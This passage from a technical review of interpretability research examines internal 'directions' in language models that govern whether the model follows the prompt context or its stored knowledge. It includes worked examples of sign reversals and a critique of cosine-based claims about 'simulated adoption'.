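The direction also depended on the subject of the question. Shih and colleagues learned one direction from questions about colours and another from questions about what objects are made of. On the material questions, the material direction had a gap closure of 57% and the colour direction 9%. On the colour questions, the colour direction reached 74% and the material direction 21%. In both tests, the swapped values came from the task being tested, so the difference in gap closure came from the directions.

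When the researchers instead took the values from colour prompts and inserted them along the material direction, they closed 68% of the gap. Average values worked about as well as values from individual prompts. These results suggest that the model distinguishes high authority from low in both tasks, but represents the difference along partly different directions.

In another experiment, with facts about countries and US states, a direction found using one set of facts distinguished high from low authority in the other almost perfectly. Swapping values along that direction had almost no effect on the answers. The researchers changed only one layer at a time, so changing several together might have had a larger effect. Still, the result is a clear example of an internal state that responds to the context without having a comparable effect on the prediction.

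Minder and colleagues' direction can push a model towards either context or stored knowledge in prompts without an instruction. Neither Lou and colleagues nor Shih and colleagues swapped natural values along it in such prompts, so we don't know how much the model's own choice depends on it.

### The same direction with opposite effects

Later layers may respond differently to the same direction from one prompt to another, even if it exists in every prompt. Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, found this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using prompts that describe two people, such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", and then ask about one of them. These facts are invented, so no stored answer competes with the context.

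Shu varied both attributes and the person in the question. In the middle layers, part of the internal state depended on whether the two attributes matched and was largely the same for every person. Shu averaged this part over training examples to get a fixed direction, then moved the state along that direction in new prompts, one way if the attributes matched and the other way if they differed.

The outcome measure was the right attribute's average logit lead over the wrong one when the two people had different attributes. In prompts with the answers "orange" and "purple", the edit raised this lead by 0.00304. In prompts that used different words for the same categories and had the answers "red" and "blue", it lowered the lead by 0.00223. Both tests used the same weights, direction and edit size.

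Shu derives the sign from how sensitive the later layers are to the edit in each condition. For prompts in which the two attributes differ, the formula reduces to

change in lead = ½ [ s(orange) − s(purple) ]

Here s(orange) is how much the edit raises the logit of "orange" relative to "purple" when "orange" is right, and s(purple) is the same quantity, still measured as orange relative to purple, when "purple" is right. s(purple) has a minus sign because favouring "orange" is then a mistake.

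Suppose the edit favours "orange" by 0.010 when "orange" is the right answer and by 0.004 when it is wrong. The right answer's average lead then rises by 0.003. If we swap the two values, the lead falls by 0.003, even though the edit still favours "orange" in every prompt. If they are equal, the average lead does not change. Whether the lead rises or falls therefore depends on how the rest of the prompt affects the later layers, so we can't predict it from the direction alone.

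Different paths through the later layers can also have opposite effects on the lead. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-1B, paths that went through selected late attention layers but bypassed the selected feed-forward layers lowered the lead by about 0.0127 logits per unit of the edit. Paths through both kinds of layer raised it by 0.0060. The net effect, including small contributions from the remaining paths, was −0.0074, so a modest change in either group of paths could alter the total considerably.

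The practical importance of the reversal is unclear, because a few thousandths of a logit would change an answer only if the alternatives were almost tied. The effect had the same sign in Llama-3.2-1B and GPT-2 small. The two kinds of prompt also differed in their wording and answers, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the reversal.

The result doesn't contradict Minder and colleagues' finding, because their direction represents a choice between sources, while Shu's represents a relation between two attributes. But it shows that a direction can transfer to new prompts with the sign of its effect reversed.

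### Whether context bypasses the stored answer

In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin (2026) argue instead that when a model follows false context, the context rotates the hidden state away from the stored answer but leaves that answer intact. The model therefore only simulates accepting the new claim.

They added false claims, some presented as new discoveries, to 300 exam questions, for a total of 1,500 trials on Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. They kept only the trials in which the model answered correctly without the claim but gave the false answer with it. For each of these, they subtracted the hidden state without the claim from the state with it to get the change the claim caused.

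Zhang and Lin first compared the lengths of the two states. The length hardly changed in Qwen, grew by about 2% in Llama and shrank by about 6% in GLM. They then compared the direction of the change with the output vector of the right answer, which determines that answer's logit. The cosine would be −1 if the change pointed directly away from the right answer and 0 if it were perpendicular. The average cosine was −0.115 in Qwen, −0.060 in Llama and −0.146 in GLM, which they interpret as nearly perpendicular.

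These measurements don't establish that the stored answer remains in the hidden state. They give the length of the whole state, which also contains information about grammar, the question and the competing answer. The logit of the right answer fell sharply in all three models.

A cosine near zero is also compatible with complete removal. Suppose the original state has a length of 100, with a component of 10 along the output vector for "Paris". A false context then adds a change that also has a length of 100, with a component of −10 along that vector. This removes the "Paris" component entirely, but the cosine between the change and the vector is only −0.1. The state's total length can also remain 100. We would expect a cosine of −1 only if the original state consisted almost entirely of the "Paris" component, as Zhang and Lin assume in their derivation.

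They also report that the cosine explains 90% of the variation in how far the right answer's logit fell in Qwen, and 87% in GLM. But the logit is calculated from the hidden state and the same output vector, so a close relationship is partly a result of the arithmetic. If anything, the finding suggests that the small part of the change pointing away from the right answer matters a great deal. The study included no interventions and no comparison with trials in which the model resisted the false claim.

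Better evidence suggests that the knowledge remains available somewhere in the model. Setting Minder and colleagues' direction to −6 recovers stored answers even though the false paragraph is still in the prompt, and JuICE does too. Neither result requires the stored answer to be present in the final hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the stored answer reaches the last position mainly after the layers that respond to the instruction. When the model follows the context, later layers may retrieve less of it.

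### How stable the mechanism is

Minder and colleagues describe their direction as fundamental to how models choose between context and stored knowledge. In support of this, one vector with fixed settings works on many facts, on several datasets and in models that were never trained on the task. This makes it more stable than the attention heads whose roles reversed in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*.

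The fine-tuned base models are the strongest evidence against the broader claim. They can follow either instruction, so something inside them must distinguish the two, but the direction from their sibling model controls them poorly. They may use the same direction with a different range of values, in which case new constants would restore control, or training may have created a different mechanism. Learning a new direction in these models and comparing it with the old one would help distinguish these explanations.

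Separate findings can also sound more alike than they are because each is called a "direction". Minder and colleagues compared opposite instructions and changed the state after layer 16 in Llama. Lou and colleagues compared prompts with and without a passage and used layer 10. Shih and colleagues compared confident claims with rumours and changed eight layers. An instruction to ignore the text, the absence of any text and a doubtful source are all reasons to rely on stored knowledge, but a model could represent them separately before they affect the same later layers.

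If they meet in one place, swapping natural values there should transfer the effect of all three. Researchers could test this with pairs of prompts that contain the same false statement and no instruction, but differ in another factor that changes the model's answer, such as the source's authority. If swapping the component along Minder and colleagues' direction also swapped the answers, the direction would mediate uninstructed choices too. If the answer changed only when the component was set to values such as 6 and −6, the direction would reliably control a choice that the model normally makes by other means.
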